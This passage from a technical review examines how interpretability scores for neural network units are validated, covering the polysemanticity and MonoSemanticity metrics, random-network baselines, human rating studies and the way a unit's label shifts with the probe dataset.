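The baseline for label agreement shows how a good baseline can expose chance agreement. Suppose a unit's 50 patches come from 50 different classes and k-means splits them into two groups of 25. Because no class occurs twice, knowing a patch's class reveals its group. The shared information is 1 bit, the class entropy is log₂ 50 = 5.64 bits, and the label agreement is 2/(5.64 + 1) = 0.30. Gupta and Kumar compute the baseline by shuffling the group assignments. Every shuffle also gives 0.30, so the z-score is 0, which correctly indicates that the apparent agreement is due to chance.

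For cluster quality, Gupta and Kumar apply a random rotation to all the embeddings, which leaves every cosine similarity unchanged. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.8 both before and after a quarter turn, which takes them to (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The silhouette depends only on distances between the inputs, so rotation changes neither the groups nor the silhouette. Every channel should therefore have a z-score of about 0 and a calibrated score of 0.5, whether or not its inputs form clear groups.

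The reported results are very different. The table gives the AUROC for telling real channels from randomised ones.

| Score | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full index | 0.940 | 0.987 |
| Cluster quality | 0.960 | 1.000 |
| Label agreement | 0.890 | 0.934 |
| Text distinctness | 0.820 | 0.874 |

The preprint attributes the AUROC of 1.000 to rotation destroying geometric structure, but it also notes that rotation preserves distances. Perhaps the code gives each embedding its own rotation. This would break up the groups, but it would also remove everything else the embeddings have in common, so almost any set of real photographs would probably beat the baseline. The AUROC could also come from small differences between runs of k-means, which starts from random centres. If the rotated copies had an average silhouette of 0.299 and a standard deviation of 0.0002, an observed silhouette of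 0.300 would have a z-score of 5 without any real difference in structure.

The preprint also gives the full index in layer 4 as 0.599 in the text but 0.987 in the table. The introduction cites a value of about 0.99, so 0.599 is probably a mistake.

The two suggested baselines for text distinctness are shuffling the text embeddings and using phrases from an unrelated domain. If shuffling means reassigning the embeddings' names, the two highest similarities and the gap between them stay the same. Using phrases from an unrelated domain does change the gap, but it mainly tests whether the original phrases suit the photographs.

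Even with sound baselines, an AUROC near 1 would be odd for a measure of polysemanticity. Monosemantic channels should score about the same as randomised ones, since neither should contain several distinct concepts. If nearly all of layer 4's 2,048 channels score above the baseline, either nearly all are polysemantic or the index also gives high values to monosemantic channels. The second explanation is more likely, because PURE's grouping greatly improved only a few hundred of ResNet50's 2,048 units.

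The same doubt applies to the preprint's claim that polysemanticity increases with depth. The median index in layer 4 is above the 75th percentile for layer 3. But the highest-scoring channels in layer 3 respond to textures and patterns such as fur and latticework, while those in layer 4 respond to things like dog faces and car wheels. Class labels describe objects, so label agreement could rise with depth even if the number of concepts per channel stayed the same.

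A sound baseline for cluster quality should preserve the number of inputs and their overall spread but remove any gaps between groups. One way to build one is to draw 50 artificial embeddings from a single Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the unit's own embeddings, then repeat the whole procedure on them, including choosing the number of groups.

This baseline would help with the photographs of one object taken from increasing distances, which had an average silhouette of 0.63 when k-means split them in half. Points with a Gaussian spread along a line average about 0.55 when split the same way. The baseline would therefore account for most of the 0.63, but not all of it, because evenly spaced points don't have a Gaussian spread. A useful second baseline would be sets of 50 photographs that people agree show one concept, because these show how much the encoder's outputs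 vary within a single concept.

Random photographs are a less suitable baseline because they contain many concepts, so a unit that scores above this baseline could be either monosemantic or mixed. Whatever the baseline, some units will pass by chance. If z-scores followed a standard Gaussian, about 47 of 2,048 structureless channels would score above 2.

### Stability and patch swaps

A ranking of units should not depend much on how many patches the researcher collects. Gupta and Kumar compared rankings from fewer patches with the ranking from 50. The rank correlation was about 0.21 with ten patches and only 0.42 with 40.

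The second figure is surprisingly low, given that the 40 strongest patches are all among the 50 strongest. Part of the instability may come from estimating each baseline from only 20 randomised versions. The conversion to a number between 0 and 1 could make this worse, since many channels with high z-scores have nearly equal indices, which small errors can reorder. These correlations do not support Gupta and Kumar's description of the rankings as robust to reasonable changes in settings.

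Changing CLIP's text encoder has a similar effect. For 200 neurons, the text distinctness scores from two encoders had a rank correlation of only about 0.21. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that distinctness depends on the model used to measure it.

They also tested whether the groups affect a neuron's activation. For ten neurons with a high index, they replaced the patch that activated the neuron most in an image and measured the change at that position. A patch from the same group raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the neuron's usual range. A patch from the neuron's other group or from an unrelated neuron lowered it.

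The result for the other group is a problem for the claim that these neurons are polysemantic. Patches in both groups activate the neuron strongly, so replacing a cat with a car should keep a cat-and-car neuron active. Gupta and Kumar interpret the fall in activation as evidence that the neuron responds specifically to one group's features, but a neuron that responded to only one group would be monosemantic. The fall might instead come from a mismatch between the new patch and the rest of the picture.

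In another control, they inserted a patch from the same group elsewhere in the image and found almost no change at the original position. They conclude that the neuron is sensitive to where a feature appears. But a convolutional channel applies the same filter everywhere, so it would probably respond at the new position, where they did not measure its activation. A more direct test of polysemanticity would insert patches from each group into neutral backgrounds and check whether patches from both groups activate the neuron while patches of other things do not.

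### Untrained networks and random units

A researcher can also randomise the network instead of a unit's activating inputs. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, for example weights drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution. They compared these with autoencoders trained on ordinary Pythia language models, across a wide range of model sizes and several ways of randomising the weights.

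In many settings, the two kinds of autoencoder had similar reconstruction quality and similar *auto-interpretability scores*, which measure how well an automatically written description of a latent accounts for its activations. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score does not show that an autoencoder has found features the network learned to compute, and they recommend routinely using random networks as a baseline.

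This result is less puzzling given that many latents depend on word form. A transformer with random weights still assigns each token its own vector, so an autoencoder can find a direction for "bank" even if the transformer is untrained. This latent is easy to describe and arguably monosemantic, so a high score for it may be correct. But the baseline shows that monosemantic latents are not evidence that the transformer has learned anything. Heap and colleagues also call for measures of how abstract a feature is, which could distinguish a latent for one token from a latent for a topic.

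Image networks need the same comparison, because even random filters respond to some colours and edges more than others. Suppose the average clarity is 0.07 for random sets of photographs, 0.30 for the units of an untrained network and 0.45 for those of a trained network. The trained units score 0.38 above the random sets, but the untrained units score 0.23 above them, so about 60% of the gain would come from the photographs and the architecture, not from training. The logical descriptions of La Rosa and colleagues passed a similar test, because they were generic at every activation range only for untrained networks.

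A less drastic baseline keeps the trained network and replaces its units with random directions in the same layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied this baseline to the residual stream, the vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Individual coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions, as one would expect, since the residual stream lacks a privileged basis.

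Random directions are a useful baseline because they change what a unit responds to, as the rotated channels in Network Dissection do. The Polysemanticity Index instead rotates the encoder's embeddings, which leaves the unit and its activating inputs unchanged.

The choice of test inputs can also inflate a score. If researchers write a description from the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and then test it on similar inputs, they never check the rest of the unit's range. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* therefore recalculates its scores using only randomly selected pieces of text. It notes that this check probably understates the quality of autoencoder latents, because they are sparser than the comparison units and fire less on any given piece.

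### Units with known answers

Random baselines reveal false positives, but they cannot show whether a score ranks polysemantic units correctly. Testing the ranking requires units whose concepts the researcher knows. *DPMI* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tests a new score, the Dirichlet Process Polysemanticity Index, on such units.

The index uses a *mixture model*, which describes data as coming from several overlapping distributions, or components. A Dirichlet process lets the number of components grow with the data, whereas an ordinary mixture model needs that number in advance. In the standard version, the next input joins an existing component with a probability proportional to the component's size, and starts a new one with probability *α*/(*n* + *α*), where *n* is the number of inputs so far. The model then gives more weight to groupings that fit the data better.

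The setting *α* still influences the count. With *α* = 1, the prior expected number of components is about 5.2 for 100 inputs and 7.5 for 1,000. The Dirichlet process therefore replaces a fixed number of components with a prior that the data can outweigh.

To calculate the index, Gupta and Kumar weight the number of components by their mean pairwise Jensen-Shannon divergence. Two components that do not overlap have a divergence of 1 bit, so they score 2 × 1 = 2 if the weighting is a simple product.

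The weighting helps correct for counting one concept twice. Suppose the model finds three components, two of which are identical fragments of the same concept. The three pairs have divergences of 0, 1 and 1, so the score is 3 × 2/3 = 2, which is the correct count. If both concepts split into two identical fragments, four of the six pairs have a divergence of 1, and the score is 4 × 4/6 = 2.67, which is still too high but closer to the correct count of two than the raw count of four.

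The mixture model's results also depend on the data it is fitted to. If it is fitted only to activation values, a unit that outputs about 5 for both cats and cars has one component and looks monosemantic. A unit that outputs 5 for distant dogs and 20 for close ones has two components, so it looks polysemantic.

On a toy benchmark, the index had a rank correlation of 0.755 with the known answers and outperformed seven other scores. Its AUROC for separating polysemantic units from monosemantic ones was 0.877. Removing the Dirichlet process lowered the rank correlation by only 0.040 to 0.045, although Gupta and Kumar call it essential.

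They also tested the index on a transformer that does modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. They used Fourier analysis, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies, to get an independent answer for each neuron. The rank correlation between the index and these answers fell to 0.255.

This is a large drop. If both sets of values were roughly Gaussian, an index with a correlation of 0.755 would put two randomly chosen units in the right order about 78% of the time. With a correlation of 0.255, this falls to 59%, while guessing would give 50%. Gupta and Kumar point out that the correlation is highly significant (*p* < 10⁻⁸), but a correlation of this size reaches that level with about 500 neurons. The *p*-value indicates that the relationship is probably not zero, but it doesn't establish that the index is accurate enough to classify individual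 neurons.

The result may reflect the task more than the index, because "concept" means something different here. A neuron that follows a wave with one frequency responds to many numbers spaced around the clock. It is simple in Fourier terms, but someone looking only at the numbers that activate it might think they are unrelated. A mixture model may also fit the toy benchmark better than it fits a real network.

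Gupta and Kumar then applied the index to six architectures and concluded that language models are more polysemantic than vision models. The difference was 0.803 standard deviations, so if the scores are roughly Gaussian, a random language unit would score above a random vision unit about 71% of the time. They call this result a robust law across modalities, but six architectures are few for such a claim. The two kinds of model may also have differently shaped activation distributions for reasons unrelated to the number of concepts.

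### What people see in a unit's top images

Pach and colleagues tested the MonoSemanticity score with 1,000 questions. For each one, they showed people the 16 images that most activated one unit beside the 16 that most activated another and asked, "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" Three people answered each question, and the majority answer counted. The 71 participants used Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and earned two cents per answer.

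According to the main text, the majority chose the unit with the higher score 79.0% of the time. Agreement rose from 55.7% when the scores differed by less than 0.1 to 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The appendix gives slightly different figures for the same groups:

| Difference in score | Number of pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 126 | 56% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 134 | 66% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 116 | 71% |
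| 0.3 to 0.4 | 125 | 81% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 116 | 85% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 114 | 93% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 122 | 94% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 84 | 96% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 63 | 100% |

The overall agreement rate depends heavily on which pairs the study includes. Pach and colleagues balanced the pairs by score difference, so large differences are far more common than in a real autoencoder. In the last-layer Matryoshka autoencoder of width 4, scores have a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.19. If they were roughly Gaussian, more than half of random pairs would differ by less than 0.2, and the rates in the table would give an overall agreement of about 69% across random pairs.

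The study's 1,000 answers agree with the score about 81% of the time whether the embeddings come from DINOv2 or CLIP. This supports the view that anisotropy matters less for ranking units than for comparing raw scores.

The participants saw only 16 images per unit, so their task did not match the score exactly and was closer to a test of clarity. Their answers also cannot establish whether the original CLIP neurons' very low scores are justified, because Pach and colleagues group the results by score difference rather than by type of unit. If people often found an original neuron's top images as focused as those of a latent with a much higher score, that would suggest that the neuron's resting level causes the gap in scores.

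Dreyer and colleagues ran separate Mechanical Turk studies for three SemanticLens measures: similarity between units, clarity and polysemanticity. They report over 218 participants and correlations above 0.74 between the measures and people's judgements.

In the clarity study, participants rated how easy it was to see the common theme in a unit's top ten image patches, and also chose the clearer of two sets. In the polysemanticity study, they saw a unit's top 20 patches and said whether these had one theme, two, three or more, or no common theme. Dreyer and colleagues scored "one" as 0, "two" and "three or more" as 1, and "no common theme" as 0.5.

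This scoring gives two themes and three themes the same value, so the polysemanticity study cannot detect the SemanticLens measure's tendency to fall when a unit has more than two concepts. An average of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because it occurs both when half the participants see one theme and half see two, and when no participant sees a theme.

All three studies excluded participants who did poorly on questions with known answers:

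| Study | Question with a known answer | Results kept |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Find the set of images that comes from a different unit | 59 of 108 |
| Clarity | Choose between one unit's images and images from many units | 74 of 90 |
| Polysemanticity | Say whether the images come from one clear unit or a mixture of two | 85 of 108 |

In total, Dreyer and colleagues kept 218 of the 306 results they collected, excluding 29%. Excluding people who answer carelessly is reasonable, especially since fast work pays better on Mechanical Turk, but the exclusions probably also raise the correlations. For the polysemanticity study, they chose the clear units by computed clarity, so people whose judgements of clarity differed from the encoder's scores were more likely to be excluded, along with those who were not paying attention.

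The similarity study has a more serious problem because it also excluded people whose confidence did not fall as expected when they rated the outlier as more similar to the other sets. Dreyer and colleagues then correlate their measure with several outcomes, two of which are confidence and perceived similarity. Selecting people whose answers follow the expected pattern makes a high correlation more likely. This affects the evidence for comparing two units, not the evidence for clarity or polysemanticity.

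In the similarity task, the remaining participants picked the odd set out 85.6% of the time, while the embeddings were right more than 97% of the time. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that computed measures may sometimes be more reliable than people, though they note that Mechanical Turk participants may not perform at their best. The task has a definite answer because two of the sets come from the same unit, so the result is good evidence that the embeddings can distinguish one unit's images from another's. However, the task does not require deciding whether a unit's images show one concept or several.

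### Similar images and single concepts

People and encoders can agree about a set of images and both be wrong about the unit. Both would probably see two themes in the toy windmills and dogs' ears of the triangular-shape unit, even though the unit responds to one shape. They could make the opposite mistake with a unit that has separate detectors for lemons and tennis balls, because its top images might all look like round yellow objects.

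The wording of the question also matters. Pach and colleagues ask at once whether images focus on the same thing and whether they look similar, so it is unclear how participants would judge a unit that responds to animals in general. Its images might show a beetle, a trout and a horse, which are all animals but do not look very similar. Dreyer and colleagues ask how many themes the images have, which is closer to asking how many concepts the unit responds to, but each person must still decide how broad a theme can be.

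Neither study tests a unit's weaker activations or what causes its strong ones. High agreement with people shows that a score captures how coherent a unit's top images look, which is useful for interpreting units from those images, but this agreement is weaker evidence about how many concepts are in the unit.

In a better test, people would predict a unit's activations on new inputs. For example, if a unit's top images show cats, trout and parrots, they would predict whether it also fires for horses. Comparing their predictions with the unit's actual activations would provide evidence about the unit itself, not just about how people see its top images.

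## What changes when the dataset changes

A unit's activating inputs all come from one probe dataset. If the unit's score or label would change with another dataset, the result describes the dataset as well as the unit. Researchers have tried changing the dataset with both text and images, and in both cases many units appeared to change meaning.

### One neuron with three meanings

BERT, a language model from 2018, can represent a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) treated each number in the final layer's vector as a neuron and looked at the ten sentences that activated it most. They used 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

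The Quora questions that most activate neuron 221 are about what a song means. The top question-answering passages begin with a date and recount a historical event. In the top sentences from novels, a character takes out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. The neuron looks monosemantic on any one of these collections. Suppose the top ten sentences have a similarity of 0.8 within each collection and 0.1 between collections. The neuron's clarity is 0.8 on each of the three collections, but 0.32 if a researcher pools the 30 sentences.

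To find out how common this is, two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set of ten sentences. They knew which collection each set came from, but not whether it was a neuron's top ten, the top ten for a random direction, or a random selection.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
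| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern on one dataset is poor evidence that a neuron represents anything in particular.

The evidence that patterns change between datasets is weaker. Bolukbasi and colleagues report an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets, but not the share of neurons whose pattern changed. The sets for the separate datasets add up to 25, so the paper's "25 neurons" seem to be 25 pairings of a neuron with a dataset. If so, the annotators judged at most 12 neurons on more than one dataset. The paper also doesn't compare two halves of the same dataset, which might sometimes give different patterns too.

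### Why the patterns change

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that each collection covers a narrow range of language. A simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's collection from its vector. For a given neuron and two collections, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, every top sentence from one collection activated the neuron more than any sentence from the other. The weaker collection may then contain nothing that activates the neuron strongly, so its top sentences would show only what activates it moderately.

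The second explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and share a topic, even if the direction does not represent that topic. This would explain the patterns in random directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this by comparing the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two sets of distances overlapped by 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not. The difference is statistically significant, but both overlaps are tiny, so the result is only modest support for this explanation.

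Some neurons do track the same thing in all four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each collection into five bands by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily across the bands. In any single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, and in the same direction for 1.6%. If the collections were unrelated, the 1.6% would be about 0.06%. The lasting relationships are therefore real, but only about 7% of those in a typical collection hold in all four. They mostly involve common words such as "can", "is" and "was", which would not give a neuron a memorable label.

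The third explanation is that people find patterns that aren't there. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

Scores for different neurons can depend on the same few unusual sentences. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest fill 48% of the places in the neurons' top tens, and a single question about a Dr. Dre lyric appears in the top ten of 56 neurons. Removing the most distant 1% or 10% of questions did not eliminate the illusion.

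Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) raises the concern that common methods can also mislead when researchers study simplified versions of trained models.

### The same image units with different labels

Image networks have a similar problem. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, applied Network Dissection twice to the same ResNet18 scene classifier, first with 19,733 images from ADE20k and then with 10,103 from Pascal. Both are parts of Broden, the dataset that Network Dissection normally uses in full.

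In the second-to-last layer, 123 units received a label above the cut-off from both datasets. According to the main text, 60 of them (49%) had very different labels. The appendix gives 69 (56%), perhaps because it counts fewer pairs of labels as near-synonyms. The table shows five of the units, with the IoU of each label.

| Unit | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Plant (0.082) | Potted plant (0.194) |
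| 318 | Computer (0.079) | Television (0.251) |
| 239 | Pool table (0.069) | Horse (0.171) |
| 257 | Tent (0.042) | Bus (0.279) |
| 446 | Pool table (0.193) | Television (0.086) |

Unit 239 could be polysemantic and respond to both pool tables and horses. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked the 69 units for this and found that only seven had an IoU above 0.04 for both of their labels. They conclude that polysemanticity does not explain the changes. But a unit's IoU for a concept is lower when the unit also responds to other concepts or when the concept is rare in the dataset, so a polysemantic unit could easily fail this check.

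Another explanation is that Network Dissection sets its threshold separately for each dataset. If a unit responds strongly to horses and one dataset has few of them, the threshold falls far enough to include weaker activations, and the label may describe those instead. The same effect occurs in the BERT collections that have no strongly activating sentences.

Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. Scenes with the same name also look different. Pascal's bedrooms tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. When Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the classifier's "corn field" output as a weighted sum of concepts, "dog" was among the top concepts with Pascal but not with ADE20k.

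They also compared the concept directions that TCAV finds. For 32 concepts common enough to learn, the directions from the two datasets had an average cosine similarity of 0.078 according to the text, or 0.087 according to the table. The directions still detected their concepts well on their own datasets, with average AUROCs of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. They may behave similarly despite the low cosine similarity, because a layer can contain several correlated signals for the same concept, and a classifier may rely on any of them. Testing each direction on the other dataset would show whether they do.

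Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they retrained the classifier's last layer on a probe dataset to reproduce the network's original predictions. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of them with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal, so ADE20k is the better choice for this network, although neither dataset covers everything the network learned to distinguish.

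### How base rates change a score

A concept's *base rate* is the share of the dataset that contains it. Some scores change with the base rate even if the unit behaves the same way.

Suppose a binary unit fires for 80% of the inputs that contain a concept and 2% of the rest. If 10% of the inputs in a dataset of 100,000 contain the concept, the unit fires for 8,000 inputs with the concept and 1,800 without it, so its precision is 8,000/9,800 = 0.82. If the base rate is 1% instead, it fires for 800 inputs with the concept and 1,980 without it, so its precision is 800/2,780 = 0.29.

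| Score | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Selectivity index | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Jensen-Shannon separability | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Precision | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| IoU | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Correlation | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Clarity | 0.57 | 0.16 |

The selectivity index and separability divide the inputs into those with the concept and those without. Both give the two groups equal weight, whatever their sizes, so neither measure changes. The clarity figures assume a random sample of activating inputs, with a similarity of 0.8 between two inputs that share the concept and 0.1 between any other pair. Since the unit is either on or off, its MonoSemanticity score would equal its clarity.

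Clarity would depend less on the base rate if the concept produced the unit's strongest activations. The top 30 inputs could then all contain the concept at either base rate, and clarity would be 0.8 for both. Clarity would fall only if the dataset had fewer than 30 examples of the concept.

At a base rate of 0.1%, the unit's IoU would be 0.038, just below Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04. A concept that easily passes on one dataset can therefore go uncounted on another. IoU and correlation are among the metrics that passed Oikarinen and colleagues' tests, while AUROC failed, so the metrics that are better at detecting a wrong label are also more sensitive to base rates.

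The stable scores are not necessarily better, since a unit can have an AUROC of 0.89 even when, at a base rate of 1%, 71% of its firings occur on inputs without the concept. The two firing rates are the most useful figures to report, because readers can use them to calculate precision at any base rate. At the base rates for dogs in each dataset, a dog detector with these firing rates would have a precision of 0.85 on Pascal and 0.17 on ADE20k. Calculating both precisions at the same base rate, such as 5%, would remove the difference.

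This correction works only if the firing rates stay the same. The 2% rate is an average over all inputs outside the unit's main concept, so it may hide a second concept. If the unit fires for every wheel and nothing else outside its main concept, the rate is 2% only because wheels make up 2% of those inputs. In a dataset without wheels, the rate falls to 0 and the precision rises to 1.

### Concepts that never appear

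No score can count a concept that is absent from the dataset, because the researcher never records how the unit responds to it. Suppose a unit responds to both cats and cars, but someone tests it only on photographs of pets. Its activating inputs are then all cats. The label "cat" fits well, the embeddings are alike, and the inputs don't divide into meaningful groups, so every family of measures would classify the unit as monosemantic.

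A large dataset reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. If a random sample of 50,000 images contains no example of a concept, the concept could still occur, at the 95% confidence level, in up to about one in 17,000 images of that kind, or about 60,000 in a billion. This limit applies only to the kind of image sampled, so a million pet photographs can't be used to estimate how often cars appear in other kinds of images.

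Similarity scores also rise on a single-domain dataset for units that have no clear concept. Suppose two random images have a similarity of 0.1 in a general collection and 0.4 in a collection of pets. A diffuse unit's clarity would rise from 0.1 to 0.4 even though the unit hasn't changed. Rescaling the score against random pairs, as for encoders with different anisotropy, would bring it to 0. The cat-and-car unit would still look pure after rescaling, because the pet collection has no images of cars.

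Finer labels can have the opposite effect. If the pet photographs have breed labels, a unit that responds to all dogs will seem to respond to many concepts. A specialised dataset can therefore make units look more monosemantic by one score and more polysemantic by another.

In their appendix, Pach and colleagues vary the encoder and the network for the MonoSemanticity score, but they don't score the same units on a second set of images. The closest comparison uses a separate autoencoder that they trained and tested on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things. Its 1,536 latents have a mean score of about 0.22, calculated from the averages reported for its five nested groups. An ImageNet autoencoder of the same type and width has a mean of 0.20. This agreement is weak evidence that scores are stable across datasets, because both the latents and the images differ.

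The lowest scores are more informative. The minimum is 0.03 or 0.04 in each of the first four iNaturalist groups, compared with 0.01 for the ImageNet autoencoder. We would expect this difference if two random photographs of living things are more alike than two random ImageNet photographs.

### Differences between scores and between training runs

Two studies can also disagree because they use different scores or because one has retrained the units. A comparison by Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, gives an idea of the size of these effects. Their method groups the contributions to a neuron's activation, much as PURE does, then builds a real subunit for each group by dividing the neuron's input weights so that the subunits' outputs always add up to the original neuron's output. Bağcı and colleagues note that the choice of dataset determines which concepts the method can find.

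They compared DUNE with the original neurons of DINOv2 and ten other ways of decomposing them, including several autoencoders, using five scores:

- *Judges' preference* is how often three vision-language models find a unit's nine top images more coherent than those of a unit from another method.
- *C-Score* is close to the MonoSemanticity score, but it uses only the top 100 images and takes the embeddings from DINOv2 itself.
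- *SIM@1* is the correlation between a unit's activation on new images and a prediction based on one concept.
- *Clarity* and *polysemanticity* are the SemanticLens measures, calculated from the top 30 examples.

The published averages give the following rank correlations across the 12 methods, with polysemanticity reversed so that a higher rank is always better.

| | Judges | C-Score | SIM@1 | Clarity |
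|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Score | 0.76 | | | |
| SIM@1 | 0.71 | 0.90 | | |
| Clarity | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.89 | |
| Polysemanticity | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

The five scores mostly agree on which methods are best. DUNE and two autoencoders, Matching Pursuit and Archetypal, rank in the top four on every score. C-Score and clarity unsurprisingly agree, since both measure the similarity of top images. The correlation of 0.90 between C-Score and SIM@1 is better evidence of agreement because SIM@1 covers the whole range of activations.

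A method's rank can still depend heavily on the score used. Semi-NMF, which factorises the activations into a set of directions, ranks first with the judges and tenth on clarity, though the same judges ranked it eighth on a different vision model. JumpReLU autoencoders rank last on clarity but seventh on polysemanticity. This fits the polysemanticity measure's tendency to fall when a unit has many concepts.

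These correlations are between averages over many units, so two scores could rank the methods identically and still differ on which units within one method are monosemantic.

DUNE's subunits have the highest average SIM@1, but it is only 0.34, so one concept typically explains only about 12% of the variance in a subunit's activation. The original neurons average 0.10, or about 1% of the variance.

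Bağcı and colleagues also measured whether a method finds the same units when they repeat it on the same data. They matched the units from two runs one to one and averaged the cosine similarity between the directions of matched units.

| Method | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|
| DUNE | 0.92 |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 0.87 |
| TopK autoencoder | 0.81 |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 0.78 |
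| BatchTopK autoencoder | 0.59 |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 0.51 |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 0.13 |
| Standard autoencoder | 0.13 |

DUNE's figure is not directly comparable with the others because the autoencoders started from different random weights each time, whereas DUNE has no random weights to vary and matches subunits only within the same neuron. For the two autoencoders that scored 0.13, the best matches among 6,144 random directions in 768 dimensions would have about the same similarity by chance, so these autoencoders appear to find entirely different latents in each run.

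The comparison concerns the units' directions, not their scores. It implies that a researcher who retrains an autoencoder on a second dataset is usually scoring different units. To isolate the effect of the probe dataset, the researcher has to keep the trained units fixed and change only the inputs.

### Retesting a score on a second dataset

The table summarises what to expect from a new probe dataset if the units stay the same.

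| Family | If a concept becomes rarer | If a concept disappears | If all inputs come from one domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-pattern scores | Group means stay the same, but precision falls | The unit looks more selective | Finer groups can make a unit look more polysemantic |
| Concept attribution scores | IoU and correlation fall, while AUROC stays the same | The count falls, or another label takes its place | Only labels from that domain can match |
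| Feature diversity metrics | Little changes until the concept no longer fills the top inputs | A mixed unit can look pure | Similarity rises for all units, even those with no clear concept |

A researcher can measure these effects with a simple retest:

1. Choose two datasets from different sources, at least one of them similar to the network's training data. Split one of them randomly in half as a control.
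2. Score the same units on both datasets and on both halves, with the same encoder, number of inputs and activation threshold. List separately any unit that hardly fires on one of the datasets.
3. Calculate the rank correlation of the unit scores between the datasets and between the halves.
4. Calculate the share of units whose best label changes, again for both comparisons. Decide beforehand which labels count as synonyms, and use only labels that occur in both datasets.

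The five units in the earlier table are among ten examples that Ramaswamy and colleagues print. For those ten, the best label's IoU has a rank correlation of −0.49 between the two datasets, and five labels change completely. These figures only illustrate the calculation, because the researchers chose five units whose two labels are similar and five whose labels differ. For all 123 units, the share of changed labels is the 49% or 56% reported above.

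The control matters because a noisy score gives a low correlation between any two sets of inputs. The Polysemanticity Index, for example, ranked channels quite differently with 40 patches than with 50. If the correlation is 0.8 between halves of one dataset and 0.6 between the two datasets, a standard correction for noise divides 0.6 by 0.8 to give 0.75, assuming the score is equally reliable on both datasets. If the correlation between halves is also only 0.6, there is no sign that the dataset matters. Similarly, if 50% of labels change between datasets, that is much less striking when 40% change between halves of one dataset.

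When a unit's label changes between datasets, the researcher can combine the datasets and compare the unit's activations. If horses and pool tables both activate unit 239 strongly in the combined images, the unit probably responds to both, or to something they share. If horses activate it far more, "pool table" was only the best description of its weaker activations on a dataset with few horses.
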